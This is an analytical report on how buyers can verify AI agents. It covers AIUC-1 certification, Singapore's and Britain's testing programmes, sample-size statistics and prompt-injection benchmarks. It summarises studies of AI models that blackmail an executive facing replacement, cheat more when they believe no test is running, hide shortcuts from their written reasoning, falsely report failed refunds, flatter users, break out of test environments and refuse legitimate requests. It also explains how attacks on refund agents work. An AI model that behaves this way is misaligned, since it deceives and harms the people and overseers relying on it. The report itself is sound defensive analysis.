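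AIUC-1 certification covers both the vendor's processes and the agent's behavior. Schellman, an audit firm that certifies companies under AIUC-1, describes three steps. AIUC's team first helps the vendor fix gaps in its policies and technology. AIUC then attacks the agent to test for prompt injection, data leaks, unsafe tool calls, harmful outputs and hallucinations (made-up false statements). Finally, an independent auditor reviews the evidence and decides whether the vendor meets the standard. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* describes a similar division of work, in which BSI audits governance, policies and operational controls. The auditors thus do roughly what they do for an ISO certificate, while AIUC tests the agent.

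Those tests cover more of the three properties than any SOC 2 or ISO audit. The prompt injection tests cover robustness, and the harmful output tests cover misuse resistance. Deception is covered least. A hallucination test might catch the agent telling a customer that a failed refund went through, but it would not show whether the agent had seen the error message.

The certificate lasts a year, and outside testing takes place every quarter, which is much better than the yearly visit for an ISO certificate. A vendor could still replace the underlying model the day after a test, and the new one might answer customers for almost three months before it was tested. AIUC also updates the standard each quarter, so a buyer should check which version a certificate refers to.

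### What it takes to pass AIUC-1

Rajiv Dattani, a co-founder of AIUC, discussed the standard with an auditor from Schellman on a podcast, *AIUC-1*. According to the episode notes, "you either pass thousands of adversarial scans or you don't". A buyer still needs to know how many attacks can succeed before an agent fails.

UiPath, an automation software vendor that was certified in March 2026, announced that its tests covered more than 2,000 risk scenarios, according to *AIUC-1*, a reference page on the standard. An agent that resisted 98% of 2,000 attacks would have failed 40 times. A bank might not mind 40 slightly rude answers, but if all 40 failures involved the same white text on a receipt, anyone who learned the trick could use it every day. A sensible rule would therefore set separate limits for serious and minor failures and require the vendor to show the buyer both the limits and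 the results. The document to ask for is the audit report, which is about 100 pages long according to the podcast notes.

The buyer should also ask what the vendor changed after failing a test. The vendor can fix the general weakness, for example by making the agent treat everything on a receipt as data, or it can teach the agent to recognize the particular attacks in the test. Either fix might let the agent pass a retest, but only the first would make it much safer against a new attack.

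Other certificate holders include the voice AI company ElevenLabs, which also contributed to the standard's technical content, and Fin, a customer service agent. Fin is the most relevant to banks and insurers because its job is similar to the refund agent's. But the certificate covers the vendor's agent under the conditions of the test. If a bank connects Fin to its own payment system, the bank has added the most dangerous tool and should ask whether the test included anything similar.

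### AIUC's commercial interest

AIUC writes the standard, helps vendors meet it and runs the tests. It has a commercial reason to want many certified customers, and its testers may be attacking an agent that their own colleagues helped to fix. The separate auditor only reduces this conflict of interest, because it relies on AIUC's test results and also earns money from certification.

AIUC's answer is to link certification to cover through the Lloyd's of London insurance market, which the podcast notes argue gives the tester "skin in the game". That argument is good if AIUC loses money when a certified agent fails. A company that collects fees gains from passing a weak agent unless it also has to pay some of the claims. If the Lloyd's insurers pay all the claims and AIUC keeps a commission, AIUC has much less at stake, although the insurers could stop working with it after a bad year.

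Insurance could also reward safer models directly, through the price. Suppose an insurer covers wrongful payments by the refund agent and expects 500 attacks a year, each for $400. If the agent gives in to 4% of attacks, the rate CAISI found for American models in the login-code test, the expected loss is

500 × 0.04 × $400 = $8,000 a year.

If 37% of prompt injection attacks succeed, as they did against R1, the expected loss is $74,000. An insurer that trusted the test could charge the first vendor up to $66,000 less, which would give vendors a financial reason to make their models more resistant to these attacks.

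There is little public evidence that insurers price AI agents this way yet. Besides the test score, they would need to estimate how many attacks an agent will face, because attackers target agents that are known to be vulnerable. The agent that fails against 37% of attacks might face 5,000 of them after somebody posts the method online. Insurers also usually set prices from years of claims, and few companies have used agents that can make payments for long enough to produce them. Until those claims exist, insurers may well cover only certified vendors and charge them all about the same price. That would encourage vendors to pass the test but give them no reason to score above the pass mark.

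### AI exclusions in ordinary liability policies

Companies are starting to have more reason to buy separate insurance for AI agents, because their ordinary policies may no longer pay for the agents' mistakes. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses for use from January 2026 that exclude generative AI from general liability policies. A business whose insurer adds such a clause has to bear the risk itself, pass it to the vendor by contract or buy separate cover. An insurer selling separate cover can insist on tests first.

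This probably increases demand for certificates like AIUC-1, but less than it might seem. General liability policies mainly pay other people for injuries, damaged property and certain wrongs such as defamation. They would not normally repay a bank for money its own agent handed to a fraudster, so an exclusion would not reduce the bank's coverage there. The exclusion matters more if the agent falsely tells a customer's employer that the customer committed fraud, and the customer sues.

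An exclusion also treats all models alike, removing cover both for an agent that resists every attack in a test and for one that obeys instructions in any receipt. By itself, it gives a buyer a reason to use less AI, or to be less open about using it, but no reason to choose the safer product. Buyers are rewarded for choosing a safer agent only if another insurer offers the excluded cover at a price that depends on how the agent behaves.

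### Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot

In February 2025, the AI Verify Foundation, a nonprofit subsidiary of the Singapore government's Infocomm Media Development Authority, launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot to bring companies that use AI together with firms that test it. The foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) describes how 16 specialist testers worked on applications from 17 organizations, including banks, an insurer, a hospital and an airport. About half of the 33 participants came from Singapore and the rest from eight other places, including the United States and Britain.

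The rules required testers to run the finished application, not just the underlying model, and excluded exercises in "process compliance". The tester had to be a different organization from the one that built or deployed the application. Among U.S. regimes for banks, insurers and hospitals, only the FDA's review of medical devices has comparably demanding testing requirements, and there the developer usually does the testing.

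The organizations chose which risks to test. Inaccuracy was by far the most common, with 15 cases, while security was among the least common, with three. This is understandable because 12 of the applications served only the organization's own staff, who are less likely than strangers to attack the software. Only three applications used a language model to direct an agent's steps, so the pilot shows more about testing assistants that summarize documents than about testing agents that make payments.

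Several testers simulated hostile use. One tried to make a manufacturer's internal chatbot reveal trade secrets, and another sent thousands of attacks to Changi Airport's public assistant. The airport also measured false refusals, in which the assistant turned down requests it was meant to handle. The federal government complained about the same fault in Claude.

One of the banks, Standard Chartered, tested a tool that drafts emails to wealthy clients. PwC measured how often the drafts contained invented or contradictory statements, and how similar the drafts were when the tool received the same inputs again. The bank's concern was partly legal, because an email that gives investment advice can break financial rules even if every fact in it is correct.

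### How the hospital tested its report summaries

Changi General Hospital brought an application that reads patients' medical reports, summarizes the key facts, and recommends follow-up according to an established guideline. The hospital mainly feared that the application would get a fact wrong or recommend the wrong follow-up for a particular patient.

The tester, Softserve, used the hospital's historical records. These were not ready for use as a test, and someone first had to add the correct answers to them, with a designated doctor involved. The starting point was then to compare the application's final output with the doctor's version. Softserve added two more checks:

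- It compared the facts that the model had extracted from the reports with the correct facts.
- It put those extracted facts through the guideline's decision tree, using ordinary software, to see which recommendation they led to.

A colonoscopy example shows why the extra checks help. Suppose a report mentions five polyps, and the guideline calls for another examination in three years after five polyps but in seven years after two. If the application recommends seven years, the hospital can't tell from that wrong answer alone what caused it. The model may have read "five" as "two", or it may have read the number correctly and misapplied the guideline. The first extra check identifies which error occurred, so the hospital knows which repair to make. If the model misapplied the guideline, the hospital could use ordinary software to apply it and keep the model for reading the reports.

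The extra checks can also find errors that a correct recommendation hides. If the guideline treats five and six polyps alike, a model that reads "five" as "six" still recommends three years. The error doesn't harm this patient, but the hospital learns from the checks that the model miscounts.

Simple programs could also score Softserve's two additions, so the hospital did not have to trust a second language model to judge the first. But the scoring required access to the intermediate steps. A hospital that buys a finished product sees only the summary unless its contract gives it more.

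### What was hard to test

Finding suitable test data was the most common difficulty, affecting 13 of the 17 cases. Many organizations had few past examples because no software had done the job before. Some had to create examples, which are useful only if they resemble what real users send. In five cases, confidentiality and privacy problems kept testers from accessing data, instructions or even the application. In four cases, testers could not see enough of what happened inside the application.

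Scoring the answers was also hard. Most testers used a language model as the judge because people cannot read thousands of answers, and most checked its decisions against those of human experts. The foundation warns that the judge can fail without anyone noticing. PwC's Leigh Bates adds that a judge from the same family as the model being tested might favor it, although PwC had not seen this happen.

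Even a standard measure can mislead a buyer. "Faithfulness" is supposed to measure whether an answer fits the source documents, but some testers count an answer as faithful only if the documents support it, while others count any answer the documents don't contradict. Suppose the refund agent gives 100 answers about the bank's policy. The policy supports 80, contradicts 5, and doesn't address the other 15, such as a promise that the money will arrive by Friday. The agent is 80% faithful by the first definition and 95% by the second, so a vendor could truthfully report the higher number.

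The tests were small because the teams spent much of their time deciding what to test. Most used a few hundred examples, though two went into the tens or hundreds of thousands. A few hundred examples can reveal common errors but not rare ones, and even professionals can misjudge how many they need. In a guest article in the report, Safeer Mohiuddin of the testing firm Guardrails AI writes that about 10,000 prompts are enough to catch a failure rate of 0.01% with 99.99% confidence. If the failures are independent, the chance that 10,000 prompts reveal at least one is

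1 − (1 − 0.0001)^10,000 ≈ 63%.

Reaching 99.99% would take about 92,000 prompts. A hospital that followed the article's figure would have a greater than one-in-three chance of seeing no failures.

The cost was more encouraging, since many of the tests took the two teams 50 to 100 hours of work in total, over two to four weeks. At $150 an hour, that would be $7,500 to $15,000. A mid-sized bank or hospital could afford this for an important product, but less easily for every product and again after every update.

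### What other buyers can learn from the pilot

The pilot's organizers deliberately sought no access to the test results. This probably made it easier to recruit companies, since few would volunteer to risk a public failure. As a result, another hospital can learn from the report how to test a summarizer, but not whether Changi's worked. Nor can anyone outside the participating companies tell how many applications did badly, or whether any company withdrew one.

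The tests also came late for a purchasing decision. Sixteen of the 17 applications were already live, although seven of those were in beta or open only to a limited group. In five cases, a vendor that planned to sell the application to other businesses had chosen which risks to test. A bank buying from such a vendor would want to add tests for the risks that concern it.

Participants asked for common standards and for accreditation of testers, so that two testers examining the same system would reach the same result. Singapore's government responded with a draft starter kit of voluntary guidelines for testing four risks: hallucination, undesirable content, data disclosure and vulnerability to attack. Singapore's Economic Development Board reported the organizers' view that testing still needs human experts at every stage.

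### Live testing in Britain

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises banks and other financial firms, has begun a similar program, AI Live Testing, in which it takes part as the regulator. The FCA (2025) expected two groups of about five to ten firms each and promised to publish an evaluation. NatWest, Monzo and Santander were in the first group. The FCA (2026) then chose eight more firms, including Barclays and UBS, and they began testing in April 2026. Advai, one of the testers in Singapore's pilot, provides the technical support.

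The second group's projects include agents that make payments, which are closer to the refund agent than almost anything in Singapore. The FCA plans to publish its evaluation in the first quarter of 2027. Firms join voluntarily, so participants may be better at testing than the average bank. If the evaluation includes error rates and successful attacks, other banks can compare those figures with their own. If it includes only examples of good practice, they will still have to find out for themselves how often their agents fail.

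## What a buyer's tests can and cannot show

When a buyer tests an AI product, as the companies in the Singapore and British programs did, a few hundred conversations can show roughly how often an agent fails with ordinary customers. They are weaker evidence of how it handles attackers, who can keep trying until something works. They are the weakest evidence of whether it deceives people, because some models behave better when they recognize a test.

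### What a clean result proves

Suppose the bank runs 300 scripted conversations with the refund agent and finds no forbidden refunds. If the agent's true failure rate is p, the chance of 300 clean conversations in a row is (1 − p)^300. The bank can be 95% confident that p is below the rate at which this chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)^300 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%.

If the agent makes no forbidden refunds in a test, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about 3 divided by the number of conversations. For 300 conversations, that limit is 1%, which would mean 10,000 forbidden refunds in a million conversations, or $500,000 if the average refund is $50. The true rate may be much lower, but 300 conversations are too few to show that. To bring the limit down to 100 forbidden refunds in a million, the bank would need 30,000 clean conversations. A program can run that many and check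 every payment against the policy, but people could not read them all to judge whether the agent's explanations were fair.

The calculation assumes that the test conversations are independent and resemble those customers will have. A bank that writes 30 scripts and runs each one ten times has 300 results but has tried only 30 situations. If the agent fails on receipts in foreign currencies and no script includes one, repeating the scripts won't reveal the problem.

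Published results need the same care. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on a browser agent running Anthropic's Opus 5 failed in all 129 test scenarios. That is an excellent result, but if the scenarios count as independent trials, the attacks' true success rate could still be as high as 2.3%.

### Attackers get more than one try

Suppose a doctored receipt fools the refund agent 2% of the time. A tester who tries it once will probably see it fail. A fraudster who sends it 50 times will probably get paid, if the tries are independent:

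1 − 0.98^50 ≈ 64%.

Real tries are not independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks on that older model succeeded 4.7% of the time on one try, 33.6% within ten tries and 63% within 100. If the tries had been independent, those last two rates would have been 38% and 99%. They were lower probably because some situations are easy to attack and others very hard, so extra tries against the hard ones achieve little. The bank doesn't know whether its refund agent is easy or hard to attack, so it should measure the success rate over many tries rather than calculate it from a single-try figure, which would be unreliable.

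The bank also has some control over the number of tries. If it stops automatic refunds on an account after three suspicious receipts, the attacker's chance of success in the 2% example falls from 64% to about 6% per account. The attacker can open more accounts, but each one takes time and an identity that passes the bank's checks.

### Prompt-injection results for 2026 models

The best public evidence comes from contests run by Gray Swan, a security firm, with AI developers and the British and American government testing institutes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models. Of these, 8,648 succeeded, including some against every model. Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

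In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent did the harmful thing and kept it out of its final answer to the user. This matters for the disaster-loan agency because its officers would read the assistant's summaries but seldom its logs. The contest made attacks easier than they usually are in practice. Participants could see the conversation so far and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, while a fraudster writing a fake receipt has to guess how the refund agent works. However, participants had only one message in which to succeed.

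Gray Swan built a benchmark from successful attacks in its contests. The scenarios include unintended financial transactions. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the July results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives results from September on a larger set of attacks.

| Model | Results published | Success on one try | Success within 15 tries |
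|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | July 2026 | 3.1% | 20.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | September 2026 | 0.4% | 4.8% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash (Google) | September 2026 | not given | 9.2% |

In the September comparison, attacks on most of the other rival models succeeded within 15 tries between 24% and 53% of the time. The differences between vendors are large enough to matter to a bank choosing a model for its refund agent. Anthropic published the comparison and did best in it, which is a reason for some caution, but Gray Swan ran the tests. Anthropic also says Gray Swan tested Claude without its special defenses against prompt injection, while the rival models may have had theirs.

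Opus 5's attack success rate within 15 tries more than doubled between July and September. It would have met a contract requirement of "less than 3% on the Gray Swan benchmark" in July but not in September. The September results included nine new scenarios and 670 new attacks, and Gray Swan also tested Opus 5 with the filters that can pass a request to an older model. A buyer should therefore compare models within one edition of the benchmark.

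The type of work matters as much as the model. Within 15 tries, attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded 4.1% of the time when it operated a computer through the screen, 0.3% when it wrote code and 0.0% when it called software tools. The gap was wider for an earlier model, Opus 4.6. VentureBeat reports that all 200 attempts in a coding environment failed, while a single attempt through the screen succeeded 17.8% of the time. The refund agent calls tools, so Fable 5.1's 0.0% is the closest match. If the vendor later has the agent click through the bank's old refund software because that software has no tool connection, the closest match would be 4.1%.

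A bank that wants its own result could try publicly known attacks, but it would learn less from them each year. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the company's latest models had "saturated" commonly used robustness tests, so the tests could no longer distinguish good models from better ones. OpenAI responded by training a model to invent new attacks. CAISI likewise found that public attacks failed against GLM-5.2 while tailored ones worked. A bank without a model like OpenAI's to generate attacks would probably learn more by hiring a few skilled people for a week to attack its own agent, with the refund tool connected, than by running a thousand old attacks.

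### Testing for misuse

A test of misuse resistance needs innocent requests as well as harmful ones, because an agent that refuses everything would pass a test made up only of harmful requests.

Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1, which is the same model as Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards, as a coding agent on both malicious requests about cyberattacks and legitimate or borderline ones. It refused 90.3% of the malicious requests and helped with 98.4% of the others. Each set had 61 prompts, and Anthropic ran each prompt ten times. If the 610 results for malicious requests were independent, the standard error of the refusal rate would be about 1.2 percentage points. But if the model nearly always answers the same prompt in the same way, there are effectively only 61 independent results, and the standard error is about 3.8 points.

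Testing with single messages can also make a model look safer than it is. On harmful requests about elections, Mythos 5.1 responded safely to 99.67% of single messages but appropriately in only about 90% of longer conversations. A bank that tests its refund agent with one question at a time would miss failures that appear only after a fraudster has sent several messages.

A good result on prompt injection doesn't imply a good result on misuse. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 says the model matched or beat Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test reported. But when Anthropic tested it as an agent without its production safeguards, it refused malicious requests least often of the models compared. It also helped with legitimate security work most often, so some buyers would consider the change an improvement.

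For some kinds of misuse, the bank has an alternative to testing. The fraudster wants to know which disputes the bank pays without investigating. If the bank keeps those rules in ordinary software and out of the agent's instructions, the agent cannot reveal them, however cleverly somebody asks. The bank would still need to test whether the agent gives general advice about fraud.

### False reports and test awareness

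The simplest kind of deception is easy to test. The bank makes the payment system return an error in 500 test conversations and counts how often the agent says the refund went through. Developers run similar tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for example, includes one with a broken search tool among its checks for deceptive interactions with users.

Such tests are informative only if the model behaves the same way in real use. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached an area under the curve of 0.83, compared with 0.5 for guessing and 0.92 for the human baseline.

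Some evidence suggests that models sometimes behave differently when they think they are being tested. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic put Claude Opus 4 in a simulated company, where it learned that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. The researchers asked the model to consider whether the situation was real. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs in which it concluded the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it concluded it was being tested. These runs may have differed in other ways, so the figures don't prove that the belief caused the difference.

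*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment from November 2026 that comes closer to showing cause. The task contained a deliberate temptation to cheat, and in some runs the prompt began with an extra line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behavior. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. For Fable 5.1, the rates were 57% and 53%, so the line made little difference. The author calls the work, done in a couple of days, very tentative, and the comparison covers only one task.

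If the refund agent responded in the same way, the bank could find false reports in 7% of its tests while 34% of real conversations contained them. The bank would not label its tests so openly, but customers called "Test User 14", round dollar amounts and a payment system that always fails in the same way would also mark them as tests.

The same post shows how easily a person can misread the results. An automated grader had marked some of Fable 5.2's solutions as cheating. The author at first thought the grader was wrong, because the model's description of its work seemed honest. The author then looked more closely and found that the numbers in the code differed from those in the description, in ways that changed what the solution did.

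### What the developer can see and the bank cannot

A developer can look inside its model. For its November 2026 assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic used tools that read the model's internal activity during simulated conversations. In 43% of the transcripts, the readings connected the model's awareness of being tested to a concrete choice it made, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema (2026) cites these figures in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* and objects that Anthropic hardly estimates how much the awareness changed the model's behavior, or in which direction. The objection is fair, because 43% could mean that the model was slightly more polite in tests or that it hid serious faults. But a bank has only the model's outputs, so it would not even learn that the awareness exists unless the model mentioned it.

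The developer also knows how it trained the model. This matters because training that acts directly on what a model writes in its reasoning can teach it to stop mentioning its shortcuts without giving them up. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), analyzes a small training run of this kind that was not part of any production model. Over the run, hacking-related terms in the model's reasoning fell by 61%, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

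If the model took 1,000 shortcuts at the start and 1,260 at the end, in line with the 26% rise, a person reading its reasoning would have missed 112 at the start and about 459 at the end, even though the reasoning looked cleaner. In a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start, so the pressure probably caused the drop in mentions.

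Google could detect this because it had the run's history and another run for comparison. A customer who received only the final model would see fewer suspicious remarks and might take that as good news. Dziemian and colleagues note that leading developers typically do not show users the raw reasoning, so most customers could not even check it.

Vendors can also examine far more outputs than a buyer can. When Anthropic monitored internal use of Mythos 5.1, it found the model overstepping its permissions or safety checks in fewer than 0.01% of the completions it examined. At a rate of 0.01%, a buyer running 300 tests would have about a 3% chance of seeing at least one case.

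Developers can sometimes argue that a model is not capable of deceiving them. *Evaluating frontier models for stealth and situational awareness*, a paper from Google DeepMind, proposes testing whether a model can work out its situation and get around oversight. A model that fails these tests very likely could not scheme successfully in real use. This argument weakens as models improve. In September 2026, Anthropic described Mythos 5.1 as among the most capable models it had tested at completing hidden side tasks undetected.

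Developers themselves are still unsure how often models notice that they are being tested. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that this awareness may be more common than the company believes. The bank also has its own customers' conversations, which the developer lacks. It can write tests that closely resemble them, and it can review real refunds afterwards, much as it compares a scorecard's predictions with defaults. Real conversations contain no sign of a test for the agent to notice. To find false "refund completed" entries, the bank doesn't need a sample, because a simple program can compare every entry with the payment records.

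### When the tested product differs from the one in use

Suppose a nonprofit asks a chatbot 200 questions about voting logistics and finds 40 wrong answers. The chatbot's developer objects that the nonprofit used the developer interface, where some safeguards were inactive. The nonprofit can check whether this matters by asking the same questions on the public website. If the error rate there is about the same, the choice of interface does not explain the errors.

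If the web results were comparable, as the nonprofit says, the choice of interface explains little of Claude's error rate. But Anthropic's point is sound in general, because safeguards around a model can greatly change its behavior. In a test of its browser product, Anthropic found that attacks succeeded 8.0% of the time against Opus 4.5 alone and 1.4% with improved safeguards. But its election tests of Mythos 5.1 showed little difference between interfaces. In longer conversations, responses were appropriate 90% of the time through the developer interface and 88% on the consumer website, with margins of error of five or six points.

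A test for voters should use the consumer website because voters do. The bank's refund agent runs through a developer interface, so good results from the website might not carry over. The bank should test through the connection its customers will use, with the same safeguards switched on.

Even if the bank knows the model's name, it may not know exactly what it is testing. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that the two products are the same underlying model with different safeguards. One product can also contain two models. When certain filters block a request to Fable 5.1, an older model, Opus 4.8, can answer instead. This happened in 23% of the runs in the September prompt-injection benchmark. It made no visible difference to robustness there: one attack succeeded in 1,653 runs on the older model, and four succeeded in 5,471 runs on the newer one.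 It could still affect accuracy or tone, and the bank might never notice that two models were answering its customers.

### Updates after the purchase

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. The company's standard tests had looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers had felt something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for this fault and released the update.

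A buyer that had tested ChatGPT the week before the update would have had accurate results for a version that was no longer in use. An overly agreeable refund agent could cost a bank money by accepting a customer's mistaken claim that the bank had already approved a refund. A developer's tests before an update also can't replace the buyer's. OpenAI missed the problem in its tests even though it had far more data and staff than a bank would.

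Developers still update models under unchanged names. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) describes an October update to both models and reports new results on jailbreaks, prompt injection and deception. A bank can reduce the problem by having its vendor use a fixed version of the model, if the developer offers one, and by testing any replacement before the vendor switches to it. But developers eventually retire old versions, so the bank can only postpone the change.

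Rerunning the old test will catch a large change but may miss a small one. If an update raised the rate of forbidden refunds from almost nothing to 0.2%, or 2,000 in a million conversations, a new set of 300 tests would show no forbidden refunds 55% of the time.

### Common failures and rare ones

Buyers' tests are still worth running. If an agent fails in 5% of conversations, 60 suitable tests have about a 95% chance of catching a failure at least once. Many known failures were much more common. Epic's sepsis model missed two-thirds of cases in Michigan, and one attack succeeded 37% of the time against agents using DeepSeek's R1. One employee could find problems of that size in an afternoon. Tests are useful even if a model behaves better when it recognizes them, because a model that fails anyway will probably fail in use too.

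Small tests are also enough for many comparisons between vendors, because the bank can choose the better agent without knowing either failure rate precisely. If 1% of attacks succeed against one agent and 24% against another, a hundred fresh attacks on each will almost certainly show which resists attacks better.

Process evidence is more useful than behavior tests when failures are rare and severe, or when their cause lies in the model's history. A bank worried that the agent might pay out $50,000 could run tests for months without seeing it happen. It would do better to confirm that the payment software rejects any refund above $100, whatever the agent requests, and to check who can change that limit. These checks take an hour, and the limit protects the bank even against new kinds of attack. The bank still needs behavior tests to catch wrongful refunds of $100 or less.

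Records are also a buyer's only practical way to learn how a model was trained. After Google's disclosure, a bank could reasonably ask a developer whether training had ever acted directly on a model's written reasoning, and how the developer had checked for effects. The bank would have to take the answer largely on trust, but a detailed answer would be better evidence than a few hundred transcripts that show no problems.

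A buyer can also ask whether the developer looks for its own failures. In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment, Anthropic reviewed its records of past cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reports that a Claude model had gained unauthorized access to the real systems of three organizations. A bank would not have found this by testing a refund agent. A buyer who ranked developers by their number of disclosed incidents would place Anthropic below a developer that had never looked, so the bank should ask every developer whether it has done a similar review.

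## How the regimes compare, and what would make buyers reward safer models

Banks, insurers, hospitals and federal agencies rely on checks, most of which examine an organization rather than an AI's behavior. Of the checks that do examine behavior, only the FDA's review of medical devices can keep a product off the market for failing a test. The table applies the five questions for any check to each regime and scheme.

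| Regime or scheme | What does it examine? | Who tests? | Which properties? | Can a bad result stop the purchase? | Does anybody repeat it when the model changes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type II | Vendor's controls | Auditor tests controls, not the product | None directly | Only if the buyer decides so | No, reports follow the calendar |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Vendor's management system | Vendor tests the product, certifier audits | Vendor's choice | Vendor can lose the certificate, but buyers may still buy | Vendor judges whether a change matters |
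| Bank model validation (SR 26-2) | Finished model, but not generative AI | Bank or outside party | Mostly accuracy | Yes, if validators have authority | Yes, through monitoring |
| OCC framework | Bank's management of its AI | Bank, if it chooses | All three in principle, with no method | No | Bank may reassess after a material change |
| NAIC supplement | Insurer's governance, models and data | Insurer | Accuracy and fairness | No pass mark | Asks only for the last test date |
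| FDA device review | Finished device | Developer, with FDA review | Accuracy in the intended use | Yes | Yes, for significant changes |
| Joint Commission certificate | Hospital's governance | Hospital | Hospital's choice | No | Hospital's choice |
| FedRAMP | Cloud service around the model | Independent assessor | Security of the service | Yes, but not because of the model's answers | Only for security |
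| GSA clause | Model and vendor's documents | Government, if it chooses | Any the government picks | Yes, but no pass mark | Government may retest at any time |
| CAISI evaluations | Mostly bare models | Government | Varies by report | No | No fixed schedule |
| AIUC-1 | Vendor's processes and the agent | AIUC, with an outside auditor | Robustness and misuse, little on deception | Vendor can fail, but buyers may still buy | Every quarter |
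| Singapore pilot | Finished application | Outside tester | Participant's choice, mostly accuracy | No | No |

A bank buying the refund agent gets neither of the strongest checks, device review and GSA's testing right.

### Why buyers rely on process checks

One explanation for checking vendor processes rather than model behavior is that process auditors already exist, as do examiners who can read their reports. State agencies supervise about 79% of American banks, and their new playbook for examiners consists of questions, documents and risk tiers (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). In June, federal examiners were asking about data access, governance controls and vendor risk (Reuters, 2026, *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*). But specialist testers exist too, and Singapore's pilot used 16 of them. A shortage of testers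 therefore explains how the habit of checking processes began better than why it lasts.

The Consumer Bankers Association's *Third Party Risk Management* (2026), written with three other trade groups after a roundtable of banks, technology vendors and regulators, suggests another reason. Examiners face almost no consequences for demanding too many documents, but missing a serious risk may damage their careers. It is therefore safer for them to ask for every policy, and for banks to keep them all on file. The trade groups want lighter examinations, so they have a reason to stress this, but the incentive is plausible.

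The similar layout of SOC 2 reports also makes process reports look easier to compare than they are. A bank can't learn from two clean reports which agent pays out on doctored receipts, but it can from the agents' attack success rates on the same benchmark.

Vendors' refusal to share information is a more serious obstacle, though mainly to getting evidence about how an AI model was built and tested. In a letter to the White House, the Consumer Bankers Association (2025) complained that banks struggle to get even part of the information they need about this. The May 2026 report adds that banks "cannot credibly threaten to take their business elsewhere" because a handful of companies supply the models and the cloud computing, and that even a cooperative vendor may be unable to explain an opaque model.

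These are good reasons why a bank cannot review a model's design, but it can still test the finished agent from the outside, as it would test a vendor's scorecard.

Banks have had one source of leverage over vendors, the text of the 2023 third-party guidance. They told the roundtable that they point reluctant vendors to specific passages, and that they feared losing this leverage if regulators made the text vaguer. One participant cited the exclusion of generative AI from the model risk guidance as an example of a damaging change. Four months later the regulators proposed third-party guidance that, according to Morrison Foerster, omits the lists of factors to consider in contract negotiation and monitoring. The proposal is not final, and the regulators extended the comment period in November, according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies extend comment period for proposed third-party risk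 management guidance* (2026).

Cost is probably the strongest reason. At $10,000 a test, which is within the range Singapore's pilot implies, 400 banks that each test the refund agent after four updates a year would spend

400 × 4 × $10,000 = $16 million a year.

One shared behavior test after each update would cost $40,000. Process audits have always had the advantage of being shared. Buyers could share behavior tests in the same way, but somebody has to organize it.

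Harm to outsiders explains something narrower, which is why even buyers who run tests seldom test for misuse.

### How the safer vendor loses the sale

In *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), the economist George Akerlof explained how good products can disappear from a market when buyers can't recognize them. His example was used cars. A seller knows whether a car is reliable, but the buyer doesn't and will pay only what an average car is worth. Owners of the best cars won't sell at that price, which lowers the average quality of the cars for sale, so buyers offer even less.

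Suppose two vendors sell refund agents. Each spends $100,000 a year to serve the bank, and one, the careful vendor, spends another $30,000 on resistance to prompt injection. As in the insurance example, the bank expects 500 attacks a year, with a loss of $400 from each one that succeeds. The attacks succeed 4% of the time against the careful vendor's agent and 37% of the time against the other.

| | Careful vendor | Careless vendor |
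|---|---|---|
| Lowest price the vendor can charge | $130,000 | $100,000 |
| Bank's losses from attacks | $8,000 | $74,000 |
| Full cost to the bank | $138,000 | $174,000 |

A bank that knew these figures would buy from the careful vendor and save $36,000. But both vendors have a clean SOC 2 report, and the bank thinks the two are equally likely to have the safer agent. It therefore expects to lose $41,000 to attacks whichever it chooses, and buys the cheaper one. The careful vendor has to stop spending the $30,000 or lose the customer.

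The bank doesn't run the $10,000 test that would reveal the difference because it doesn't know beforehand whether there is one. If it thinks there is a one in four chance that the vendors differ this much, the test saves it 0.25 × $36,000 = $9,000 on average, which is less than the test costs. Two banks that split the bill would each pay $5,000, which is less than the $9,000 each would save on average.

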